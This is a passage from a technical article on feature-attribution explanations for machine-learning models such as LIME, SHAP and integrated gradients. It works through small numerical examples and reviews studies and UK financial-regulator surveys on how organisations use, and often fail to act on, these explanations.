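# Limits of feature-attribution explanations and why organisations struggle to act on them

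## How feature-attribution tools score a prediction

Feature attribution explains a predictive model by giving each of its inputs a score. If a bank's model puts an applicant's chance of default at 12 per cent, an attribution method divides that figure, or its difference from the average prediction, among income, existing debt, years in the job and the model's other inputs. Organisations use the scores to check models before release, brief the staff who review individual cases and give reasons to the people a decision affects. The two best-known tools are LIME, from 2016, and SHAP, from 2017. Both work on models that are already trained, including complex ones.

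A model here is a function that takes a row of input variables, called features, and returns a number, called the prediction. Training fits the function to past cases with known outcomes. Suppose a subscription company wants to predict which customers will leave. Its model has two features, the number of recent support calls (C) and the time since the customer last logged in (L), and for one customer it predicts a 0.70 chance of leaving. The company must also choose a decision threshold, say 0.50, and someone phones the customer with an offer if the prediction is above it. This threshold is a business choice and is not part of the model. The methods below explain the 0.70, and they would give the same scores if the threshold were 0.90.

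Real models have dozens or hundreds of features, and on business tables they are often ensembles of decision trees. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) calls these the most popular non-linear models in use. Each tree sends a case left or right at a series of splits (more than three calls? more than thirty days away?) until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. The ensemble combines the numbers from many trees. A person can read one small tree, but nobody reads a thousand, so people use an explainer, a tool that explains a model already trained.

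A global explanation describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, while a local explanation describes one prediction. The two can differ without either being wrong. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out that a feature can matter globally but not locally, and vice versa.

### Permutation importance and partial dependence

The simplest global score measures how much worse a model predicts when one feature's values are shuffled. *Permutation feature importance*, part of the guide to the widely used Python library scikit-learn, describes the method. It first measures how well the model predicts on a dataset. It then shuffles one column at random, so that each customer gets some other customer's number of support calls, and measures again. The feature's importance is the average loss of performance over several shuffles.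 In the guide's example, a linear model of diabetes progression explains 0.356 of the variance in held-out patients. Over thirty shuffles of each feature, the average loss is 0.176 for body-mass index and 0.088 for blood pressure.

Measuring a feature's importance by scrambling its values goes back to Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) extended the method to any model and defined the score as the model's expected error with the feature scrambled divided by its ordinary expected error. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means scrambling it doubles the error. The ratio describes one particular model, and scikit-learn's documentation warns that a feature of little importance to a bad model could be very important to a good one.

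Permutation importance gives no direction. It can show that the customer-loss model relies on support calls, but not whether more calls raise or lower the prediction. A partial dependence plot fills that gap. Set the number of calls to zero for every customer in the dataset, leave the other columns alone, and average the model's predictions. Do the same with one call, two calls and so on, and draw the averages as a curve. In the notation of scikit-learn's *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, slightly adapted, the height of the curve at the value $x_S$ is

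$$pd(x_S)=\int f(x_S,x_R)\,p(x_R)\,dx_R,$$

where $f$ is the model, $x_R$ stands for the remaining features and $p$ for their distribution in the data. One can also skip the averaging and draw a separate line for each customer, an individual conditional expectation curve. A flat average may turn out to consist of lines that rise for new customers and fall for old ones.

### LIME

LIME scores the features behind a prediction by approximating the model near that one case with a linear formula that a person can read. It first makes many altered copies of the case by switching off some of its features at random (for a text, deleting words). It runs the original model on every copy and records the outputs. It then fits a linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original case. The coefficients of that linear model are the scores.

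Ribeiro and colleagues write the procedure as a minimisation:

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $x$ is the case, $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that records which features the copy keeps. The simple model is $g$. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ grows, and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, keeps the explanation short. In the paper it allows at most $K$ non-zero coefficients, and the tool picks the $K$ features before it fits their coefficients. With 5,000 altered copies, explaining one prediction of a thousand-tree forest took under three seconds on a 2016 laptop.

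In one of the paper's demonstrations, such scores revealed a flaw that could not be seen from the classifier's accuracy alone. The classifier separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and was right on 94 per cent of held-out messages. But LIME's scores for one message put the weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group.

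### Shapley values

SHAP adapts a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among partners who contribute unequally and whose contributions depend on who else has joined. SHAP treats the features as the partners and the prediction as the proceeds. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, were not the first to apply Shapley's method this way, but most people encounter it through their SHAP software.

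One needs to know what the model would output on average if only some features had been revealed. For the customer above, suppose the expected output is 0.20 with neither feature known, 0.30 with only C known, 0.40 with only L known, and 0.70 with both. The task is to divide the rise from 0.20 to 0.70. Reveal the features one at a time and credit each with the change it brings:

| Order | Credit to support calls (C) | Credit to time since login (L) | Total |
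|---|---|---|---|
| C, then L | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 | 0.50 |
| L, then C | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The credit each feature gets depends heavily on the order in which the features are added. Nothing about the customer makes one order better than the other, so the Shapley value averages the credit across both. C gets 0.20 and L gets 0.30, which add up to the 0.50 rise from 0.20 to 0.70.

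For $d$ features the general formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

$N$ is the full set of features and $S$ is any subset without feature $i$. The value function $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The bracket is the change in $v$ when $i$ is added to $S$, and the fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With two features, both fractions are one half, and the formula reproduces the table. The features outside $S$ can be filled in in different ways. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), a study of fraud analysts and other reviewers, compares eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they do this.

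The Saabas method, an earlier unpublished heuristic for trees, shows why averaging over orders matters. It credits features in only one order, the order in which the tree splits on them. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues tested it on trees that compute an AND, where the output is high only if every condition holds, so all features play the same part. Features near the root got much less credit than features near the leaves. The researchers also found that a feature's Saabas score can fall when the model is changed to depend more on that feature.

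### What the axioms promise

Shapley proved that only one way of dividing $v$ meets four conditions, or axioms. The scores must add up to the difference between $v$ with every feature known and $v$ with none known (efficiency). Two features that add the same amount to every subset must get the same score (symmetry), and a feature that adds nothing to any subset must get zero (dummy). If one model's value function is the sum of two other models' value functions, each feature's score must be the sum of its scores in those two models (additivity).

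These axioms allow only one set of scores, and the reason also shows where the 0.20 and 0.30 come from. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a mathematical survey of the field, outlines the argument. Any value function is a sum of simple pieces, each of which adds a fixed amount once every feature in some group is known and nothing before that. Within a piece, the dummy axiom gives zero to features outside the group, while symmetry and efficiency force an equal split among those inside it. By additivity, a feature's total score is the sum of its scores across the pieces. In the customer-loss model, C alone is worth 0.10, L alone is worth 0.20, and the pair is worth a further 0.20 that neither brings by itself. Each feature keeps its own piece and half of the joint one, so C gets 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and L gets 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30.

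Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a different list of properties, which SHAP users are more likely to see. Local accuracy is the same property as efficiency. Missingness means that an absent feature gets no credit. Consistency rules out the Saabas anomaly by requiring that a feature's score not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

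All of this concerns how $v$ is divided once someone has chosen it. The axioms guarantee that the scores add up to the difference between the two model outputs being compared, and that the order in which features are revealed doesn't affect them. A model that predicts badly still gets scores that satisfy every axiom, so satisfying them doesn't show that the model is accurate. C's 0.20 is the part of the difference attributed to that feature. It doesn't mean that the customer would be 0.20 less likely to leave after fewer support calls.

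### Computing Shapley values: KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

Every feature is either in a subset or out of it, so $d$ features form $2^d$ subsets, and the formula requires $v$ for all of them. That means four values for two features and 1,048,576 for twenty. Each value of $v$ is an average over background data, the cases the tool uses to fill in absent features. With a hundred background rows, explaining one customer's prediction takes about 105 million runs of the model. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for the direct calculation at about twenty features.

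Some models have a structure that allows their scores to be computed exactly without excessive computation. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists several, of which linear models are the easiest. If a linear model's features are independent, the score of feature $i$ is its coefficient times its distance from the average, $w_i(x_i-E[x_i])$. For a model with no known structure, the scores are estimated.

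KernelSHAP, the estimator that works on any model, came out of a comparison with LIME. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression returns exact Shapley values if one drops the complexity penalty and replaces the distance weights with

$$\pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

These weights are largest for subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full. With ten features, a subset of one counts 70 times as much as a subset of five. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, so in practice the fitted line has to pass exactly through the outputs for both.

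The customer-loss example is small enough to solve this way by hand. The line must start at 0.20 and reach 0.70, so the two coefficients must sum to 0.50. That leaves two subsets to fit, C alone and L alone, with equal weight. Coefficients of 0.10 and 0.20 would match their outputs exactly, but they fall 0.20 short of the required sum. Least squares splits the shortfall evenly, giving coefficients of 0.20 and 0.30. With LIME's own weights and the same four outputs, the scores are about 0.25 and 0.35 on top of a constant of 0.09, if the squared distance is the number of hidden features, $\sigma$ is 1 and there is no penalty. These add up to 0.69, slightly below the prediction of 0.70.

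An exact fit of the regression still needs every subset, so reducing the computation requires fitting it to a sample. As *RelShap* (2026) describes the procedure, KernelSHAP enumerates all $2^d-2$ remaining subsets if the user's limit on model runs allows it. Otherwise, it divides the probability among subset sizes and then draws subsets at random. The estimates approach the true values as the sample nears the full $2^d$, which *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) derives from a 1988 theorem. With smaller samples, scores vary somewhat from run to run. Newer estimators produce more accurate scores from the same sample. *PolySHAP* (2026) fits a curved surface that includes interactions between features, then computes the Shapley values from it, and its estimates were more accurate than KernelSHAP's in the paper's experiments. However, the same paper cites a 2025 benchmark that placed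 KernelSHAP among the four most accurate estimators.

TreeSHAP avoids sampling but works only on trees. The calculation of $v(S)$ for one tree starts at the root. Where the tree splits on a known feature, the calculation follows the customer's branch; where it splits on an unknown one, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each by the number of training cases that took it. Doing this separately for every subset takes time proportional to $TLM2^M$, for $T$ trees with up to $L$ leaves each and $M$ features. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues found a way to process all the subsets in one pass down the tree. At each branch, the algorithm records the share of subsets that goes that way, with a separate tally for each subset size because the Shapley weights depend on size. At the leaves, it converts the tallies into credit for each feature on the path. The time is then proportional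 to $TLD^2$, where $D$ is the depth of the deepest tree. With 30 features and trees six levels deep, this replaces a factor of about 32 billion with a factor of 36. Because Shapley values are additive, each feature's score for the ensemble is the sum of its scores for the individual trees.

The result is exact for the chosen value function and does not vary between runs. On a kidney-disease dataset with 333 features, the same team estimated that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time for comparably steady scores. TreeSHAP is fast enough to compute local scores for every customer, and averaging their absolute values for each feature gives a global explanation. It comes in two variants, one that fills in absent features from the training counts stored in the tree, as above, and one that uses separate background data. Engineers have continued to speed up both the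 method and the hardware it runs on, and *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) notes that some teams now train a tree ensemble to imitate a more complicated system just so they can run TreeSHAP on the imitation.

### Integrated gradients

Neural networks have no such splits, but attribution tools can use their gradients. The gradient of a network's output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes, and standard software computes it for all features in one pass. The gradient at the case being explained is a poor score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although that input is responsible for the entire rise.

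Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along the way. Choose a baseline $x'$, a single fixed reference input. Move in a straight line from the baseline to the case $x$, collect each feature's slope at every point, and multiply the average slope by the distance that the feature has travelled:

$$IG_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

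In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral. Suppose the customer-loss model were the smooth function $f(c,l)=0.20+0.10c+0.20l+0.20cl$, scaled so that the baseline customer has $c=l=0$ and the customer in question has $c=l=1$. Setting $c$ and $l$ to 0 or 1 gives the four outputs used earlier. The slope for calls at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line is $0.10+0.20\alpha$, which averages to 0.20. The slope for time since login is $0.20+0.20\alpha$, which averages to 0.30. The scores again sum to 0.50, the change in output from the baseline. They match that change for any smooth model, because the slopes collected along a path always add up to the change in output between its ends.

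Integrated gradients has its own axioms. Two networks that compute the same function must get the same scores, even if they are built differently, and interchangeable features with equal values must get equal scores. Later work found counterexamples to the original claims that only integrated gradients satisfies such axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies within a defined class of methods.

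Integrated gradients matches the Shapley value in the customer-loss case because of the particular function used there. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the two methods differ. The output is the smaller of two inputs, both baselines are zero, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to the first input, because that input is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline, so only increasing it raises the output. The Shapley value gives each input one half, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have increased. Both sets of scores add up to the output, and Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either, although they were proposing integrated gradients themselves.

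## Deciding who the explanation is for and what they can change

In the customer-loss example, every reader sees the same scores, 0.20 for support calls and 0.30 for time since login, but readers differ in what they can do next. The data scientist who built the model can remove a feature and retrain it. The call-centre agent who phones the customer can't change the model or undo the support calls. So before choosing an explainer, someone should write down who will use the explanation, what decision that person faces, what they have the authority to change, and which question the explanation has to answer.

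Once that is written down, the company can check whether the scores would affect what an agent does. An agent might see a prediction of 0.70 with scores of 0.20 and 0.30, or the same prediction with scores of 0.45 and 0.05. If the company gives its agents one script and one discount, the difference doesn't matter, because every customer above the threshold gets the same call. If agents may also pass customers with unresolved faults to a technician, the two sets of scores might lead to different calls, though the agent might still choose wrongly.

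The table below applies the exercise to a lender whose model predicts default. The last column lists typical powers, which vary between lenders.

| User | Decision | Question | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Whether to release the model or rework it | Does the model rely on something it shouldn't? | Features, training data, type of model |
| Case reviewer (here a loan officer) | Whether to follow the model on one application | Has the model missed or misread something about this applicant? | The outcome of this case, within set limits; requests for more documents |
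| Manager | How many applications to approve, and with what staff | What happens to losses and workload if the threshold moves? | Decision threshold, staffing, the loans on offer |
| Compliance officer | Whether the model may go into use, or stay in use | Does the model use its features lawfully, and can the lender give true reasons for a refusal? | Approval of the model, conditions on its use, the tests and records it needs |
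| Affected person | Whether to correct the file, contest the refusal or apply again | Why did the lender refuse me, and what would get a different answer? | Errors in the application, the amount requested, some of their own finances |

Suppose the applicant's postcode gets the largest attribution score in a refused loan application. The developer can find out why the model relies on postcode and train a version without it. The compliance officer may worry that postcode is a proxy for ethnicity, and can hold the model back until somebody has checked. The loan officer can't change how much weight the model gives to postcode but may be able to approve this applicant anyway. A score on a single case is nearly useless to the manager, because choosing an approval threshold requires counts of good and bad loans at each possible threshold. The applicant learns something about the refusal but is unlikely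 to act on it, since that would mean moving house.

People can change the model, a single decision, or the facts the model takes in. Attribution scores describe the model, so they are most directly useful to someone who can change it. Everyone else needs a further step to get from the scores to an action.

### Who reads the explanations

In the early interview studies, the people reading explanations were mostly those who could change the model. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, drew on interviews with roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. To their knowledge, nobody had previously studied how organisations with working models use explanation methods.

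About twenty of the fifty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. They mostly wanted help with debugging, such as finding out why a model did badly on certain inputs, or whether it would do as well with five features as with sixty. Some wanted a warning when incoming data drifted from the training data, particularly in the model's most important features. Those at financial firms needed internal risk and legal teams to approve every model, and hoped that explanations would help. Others needed reasons to give customers who complained.

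The other thirty or so described what their organisations had deployed. Feature attribution was by far the most common method, and Shapley values were its most common form. The usual readers were engineers and data scientists checking a model before release, followed by domain experts such as loan officers and content moderators. Nobody reported deploying a global explanation. Of the eight deployments the paper lists in detail, five served engineers and the other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None served the person whose loan, premium or post was at stake. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice in the field, so ordinary companies may well have been doing less.

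In the three deployments for non-engineers, the organisations judged the explanations by "completeness". This is another name for the efficiency axiom, so exact Shapley values always meet it, whether or not a loan officer makes better decisions with the scores than without them.

One case shows that the same scores can help some users but not others. A company that Bhatt and colleagues call Organisation A explained credit models for banks. It generated Shapley values after decision-makers had vetted the model's outputs and decided whether to override them. Risk analysts then used the scores before launch to check that the model relied on the features a person would use. Scores produced at that stage are useful to an analyst who can hold a model back, but they come too late to help a loan officer who has already decided a case. The banks' customer support teams could also use the scores, converted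 to percentages, to tell people what had gone into a decision. The paper's example is "55% of the decision was decided by your age", which an applicant cannot act on. Applicants did not yet see the explanations as reasons for the model's output, although Organisation A hoped they eventually would.

Engineers at another company, Organisation B, were better placed to act on explanations because they owned their models. These models recognised drivers' facial expressions from video, and heatmaps showed which parts of the image each model used. The detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. That was fine for detecting smiles but not for detecting raised cheeks, and the engineers could change the models to address such shortcuts. For drowsiness, they trained separate models for signs such as closed eyes and yawns, then combined the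 results in a simple final model that was easy to interpret. However, they could only inspect the heatmaps one video at a time and found no useful way to combine them across 100 million frames.

Explanations rarely reached the people affected. Organisations generally treated their own experts' judgement as the standard of truth, and the scores often conflicted with it, partly because models pick up correlations with no causal basis. Some organisations therefore had an expert check each explanation before anyone else saw it. Three organisations raised privacy concerns because explanations can leak information about the model or its training data. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium, but the calculation took too long and the customers it identified were often outliers.

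Bhatt and colleagues also found that organisations had no settled way of deciding why they wanted an explanation. One research scientist described explainability as "strongly advised and marketed by higher-ups", and sometimes it became a box to tick. Bhatt and colleagues recommend identifying who will read the explanation, asking them what they would need in order to understand, trust or contest a prediction, and then establishing whether they will only look at the explanation or also send corrections back to the model. In their conference slides, they add a step for designing the workflow and attribute SHAP's popularity to convenience alone.

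Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 industry practitioners and found that making sense of a model often took cooperation between people in different roles, who compared their ideas of how it worked. They were often trying to build trust in one another as well as in the model. On this account, an explanation can be useful without leading directly to a change, for instance by settling an argument between a developer and a product manager, though this benefit is hard to measure. Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*, reported on a day-long workshop that brought academics, industry experts, lawyers and policymakers together to find a common vocabulary, because so little work had gone into getting these groups to talk to one another.

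Habiba and colleagues (2024) at the University of Stuttgart found much the same division of labour a few years later in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, for which they interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies. The practitioners often used SHAP and LIME to understand their models, but typically made tailored explanations for particular groups of stakeholders. Communicating with non-technical people and the lack of a standard approach were recurring difficulties.

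### How common the methods are in UK finance

A few dozen interviews can't show how widespread the tools are, but regulators have surveyed financial firms in Britain. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, covered 118 firms, including 50 UK banks. Three quarters of the firms used AI. Of those, 81 per cent used some explainability method, and more than half used at least three. Feature importance was the most popular, at 72 per cent, followed by SHAP at 64 per cent. It is unclear whether these two figures are shares of all AI-using firms or only of those using an explainability method.

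SHAP's popularity fits the models that firms were running. Gradient boosting, which builds tree ensembles of the kind TreeSHAP handles, accounted for 32 per cent of reported uses of AI. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, came second with 10 per cent.

These percentages count firms, so a bank where one analyst runs SHAP once a year counts the same as a bank that shows scores to every loan officer. Among firms using AI or planning to, 46 per cent reported only a partial understanding of their AI technologies, and 34 per cent reported a complete one. The Bank of England attributes the partial understanding largely to models bought from other companies.

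Bought models have become more important since. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey in its series, received responses from 196 firms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the main results. AI was in use at 86 per cent of firms. Outside suppliers provided 39 per cent of AI systems, up from 33 per cent in 2024, and 53 per cent of the systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35 per cent. Some 34 per cent of respondents cited limited transparency as an obstacle to adopting outside systems. The regulators warn that comparison between the surveys is limited because their respondents and scope differed.

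When a bank buys its model, the developer's row of the table applies to another company. Staff at the bank may find that a feature's score is far too large, but they can't retrain the model. They can complain to the supplier, move the threshold, restrict the model's use or stop using it. An explanation for them should help with one of those choices.

The 2024 figures on methods also describe an older mix of technology. Generative AI made up 56 per cent of the systems reported in 2026. Scores for a handful of named input columns suit a credit model much better than a system that drafts emails, so the shares for SHAP and feature importance shouldn't be applied to all the AI these firms now run.

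### Explanations that name nothing to change

Explanation methods can be widely adopted and still have little effect. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, that organisations often generate explanations and then discard them without acting on them. They blame the way researchers design the methods. Most methods reveal something about a model but don't specify which part of the system someone could change in response, who may change it, or within what limits.

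A developer might respond to an explanation by changing the model's parameters or its training data. A domain expert might want to impose a safety rule but have no authority to retrain the model. Unless someone specifies which of these changes is possible, there is no definite answer to what should follow from the explanation, and Moshkovitz and colleagues call the problem "ill-posed". They want explanation tools built around the user's role that pass the user's response back to the part of the system it concerns. They accept that understanding a model can be a goal in itself, but criticise explanations meant to support a decision, a repair or oversight.

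Counterfactual explanations come closer to what people affected by a decision want, because they show which changes to the inputs would have changed the outcome. For instance, a slightly higher income might have secured a loan. Their aim is at least well defined, and the developer can restrict the search to inputs that a person is able to change. Without that restriction, a counterfactual can describe the model accurately but depend on a change the applicant can't make, such as being younger.

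Moshkovitz and colleagues reviewed 617 explainability papers from the 2023 to 2025 editions of three leading machine-learning conferences to find out what researchers had been working on instead. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each paper. New methods were the main contribution of 77 per cent of the papers. Only 11 per cent formally defined explainability. Some 56 per cent included experiments on faithfulness, the match between an explanation and what the model computes, and 11 per cent included studies with human users.

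The review measures what papers claim, and its accuracy check was small. The researchers answered 25 of the questions by hand and agreed with Gemini on 88 per cent of them. The findings also apply more to machine-learning research in general than to the tools a bank would use. Only a quarter of the papers were mainly about explaining models after training, 18 per cent were mainly about feature attribution, and nearly half showed applications to images. The review left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Most of the papers (76 per cent) claimed some concrete benefit, such as finding a bug or improving a model. The figures support the criticism that researchers seldom test explanations on people, but they don't establish that the explanations are useless.

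The team also surveyed people who had used such methods in a recent project. Of 43 respondents, nine had worked only with models simple enough to read directly, and the main results leave them out. The table gives the answers of the remaining 34, who could choose more than one option.

| Answer | People (of 34) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used feature attribution | 24 | 70.6% |
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 18 | 52.9% |
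| Chose a method because it was popular | 16 | 47.1% |
| Chose a method because rigorous research backed it | 10 | 29.4% |
| Did not know how to check the quality of explanations | 15 | 44.1% |
| Found the results hard to understand or explain to end users | 15 | 44.1% |
| Had trouble fitting the methods into their workflow | 13 | 38.2% |
| Found the explanations at least moderately helpful | 26 | 76.5% |

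Users of feature attribution named 16 different techniques between them and chose more on convenience than on evidence, much as the 2020 slides had suggested for SHAP. Eight people had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of them assumed they were because the explanations matched what they expected. That is a poor reason, since an explanation is most valuable when the model is doing something its developer did not expect.

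The finding about workflows is weaker than it sounds in the paper. Moshkovitz and colleagues write at one point that 38.2 per cent "could not integrate explanations into workflows", but these people had ticked an option for having encountered challenges in doing so, and some may have succeeded in the end.

The paper is pessimistic, but the last row of its survey is more favourable. Fifteen people said explanations had helped significantly and eleven said they had helped moderately, while only one reported no help at all. Even if the 34 respondents had been a random sample, which they weren't, the 44 per cent who reported significant help would be uncertain by about 17 percentage points in either direction. The researchers acknowledge that people who like explanation tools are more likely to answer a survey about them. They also cite earlier evidence that data scientists can be enthusiastic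 about explanations, including SHAP plots, while misreading them.

Twenty-four of the 34 respondents worked in academia and only six in industry. Their most common aims were to understand patterns in data, increase trust and debug models, and just three mentioned complying with regulations. Twenty-one had intended their explanations for machine-learning researchers and practitioners. Many of these people could probably retrain the model themselves, a power that other users lack. Their satisfaction would therefore be unsurprising, and it is poor evidence about loan officers. Half the respondents included domain experts among their intended readers, but the published results don't separate their answers from the rest.

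The complaint about actionability still holds despite the favourable ratings, though it may put too much of the blame on the methods. In the postcode example, the right response to the same score was retraining, a compliance check or an override, depending on who was reading it. No attribution algorithm could have worked that out from the model and the data, because it depends on the reader's job. An organisation can supply that information, and it would anyway have to do much of the translation that Moshkovitz and colleagues ask of researchers.

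They also consider the objection that useful methods often come before the theory, as happened in deep learning. They answer that deep learning had a clear measure of progress in the accuracy of predictions on shared benchmarks, and explanation research has nothing comparable. But a single organisation that has named a user and a decision can count how often the explanation changed that decision and how often the change was right. Field experiments in companies do a version of this, and they provide much better evidence than asking people whether an explanation helped.

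## Choosing what it means for a feature to be absent

The Shapley calculation for the customer-loss model used an expected output of 0.40 when only the time since login was known. The model can't produce that figure directly, because it needs both the time since login and the number of support calls to return an output. To treat support calls as absent, an explainer still has to feed in some number of calls, and it usually feeds in many different numbers and averages the outputs. Leaving the value blank doesn't avoid the problem, even if the model accepts blanks, because a model trained on data with blanks treats them as information, perhaps as a sign that an applicant skipped a question.

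The value function $v$ depends on the numbers substituted for absent features, and the Shapley axioms don't restrict which numbers to use. Two analysts who choose different numbers can therefore compute exact Shapley values for the same model and customer and get different scores. There are four main ways to choose the numbers.

| What replaces an absent feature | Question the scores answer | What the method needs |
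|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline: its value in one reference case | Why does this prediction differ from the one for the reference case? | A reference case that people can defend |
| Marginal sampling: values from background data, whatever the known features are | How does the model's output respond to each input? | Background data, and sensible model outputs for odd combinations |
| Conditional sampling: values that usually accompany the known ones | How much does learning each feature change the expected prediction? | An estimate of how all the features vary together |
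| Causal sampling: values that would follow if someone set the known features | How does each feature affect the prediction, including through other features? | Knowledge of which features cause which |

### Fixed baselines

A fixed baseline takes the least computation, because each subset of features needs one run of the model instead of an average over many. Integrated gradients needs a baseline too. Different baselines give different scores, each correct for its own comparison. In the earlier example, a baseline of $c=l=0$ gave scores of 0.20 for support calls and 0.30 for time since login. If the baseline is instead a customer halfway along both scales, whose predicted chance of leaving is 0.40, the scores become 0.125 and 0.175. If the baseline customer called just as often as the customer being explained but logged in recently ($c=1$, $l=0$), support calls score 0 and time since login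 scores 0.40.

Sarpong and Commey list the usual choices of baseline: a row of zeros, the population average, random draws from the training data, or a reference built for the purpose, such as a blurred copy of an image. Many gradient tools use zeros, which is reasonable if every column has been rescaled so that its average is zero. On raw data, however, it compares a loan applicant with someone whose age and income are both zero. A feature that equals its baseline value always scores zero, so if the baseline is the average, income scores zero for an applicant with an average income, however heavily the model relies on it.

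That property can be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest explaining a refused loan with a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant can't change, such as age. The method then attributes the whole difference in the prediction to the remaining features. They concede that someone has to choose the baseline and keep it in mind when reading the scores, and that sometimes no single baseline is compelling. One can then draw many baselines at random from the data and average the results, which amounts to marginal sampling.

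### Marginal and conditional sampling on one small model

A model with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, shows how marginal and conditional sampling differ. The model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. Both inputs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. In the case being explained, both inputs equal 1, so the prediction is 1, while the average prediction is 0.

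| Features known | $v$, marginal | $v$, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. With $x_2$ known and $x_1$ absent, marginal sampling draws $x_1$ from the whole population, where it averages 0. Conditional sampling draws it from cases whose $x_2$ is also 1, and among those $x_1$ averages 0.8. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders gives

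$$\text{marginal: }\ \phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=1,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0,$$

$$\text{conditional: }\ \phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0.8)=0.6,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.8-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.4.$$

Conditional sampling gives an attribution of 0.4 to a feature that the model never uses. In general, the unused feature's attribution is half its correlation with the feature the model does use, so two perfectly correlated features share the credit equally.

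This does not breach the dummy axiom, because the axiom concerns $v$, and learning $x_2$ raises the conditional $v$ from 0 to 0.8. Suppose $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is rent. The score of 0 means that typing a different rent into the application would not change the prediction. The score of 0.4 means that someone who learned the applicant's rent would have reason to expect a higher prediction, because people with high rents tend to have high incomes. When features are independent, learning one gives no information about another, so the two kinds of sampling give the same result.

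SHAP software gives users something closer to the marginal scores, although Lundberg and Lee defined $v$ as a conditional expectation. KernelSHAP assumes independence because conditional distributions are hard to estimate. The TreeSHAP variant that uses training counts looks conditional, but it gives no credit to a feature that appears in no tree. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, tested this variant on ten skewed, correlated features. Its average distance from the true conditional values was 1.181, compared with 1.182 for KernelSHAP and 0.199 for their own best estimator.

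### Combinations that cannot exist

Marginal sampling has its own serious weakness, because it can create unrealistic combinations of feature values. Suppose an applicant wants to borrow £300,000 and repay £1,600 a month. To treat the repayment as absent, the explainer keeps the loan amount and takes a replacement repayment from a background row, which happens to describe a £5,000 loan repaid at £160 a month. The model then scores a £300,000 loan with repayments of £160 a month, which would take 156 years to clear even without interest. The training data does not constrain the model's output for such a loan. A tree ensemble returns whatever its leaves hold for that combination, and the explainer averages it with the other results.

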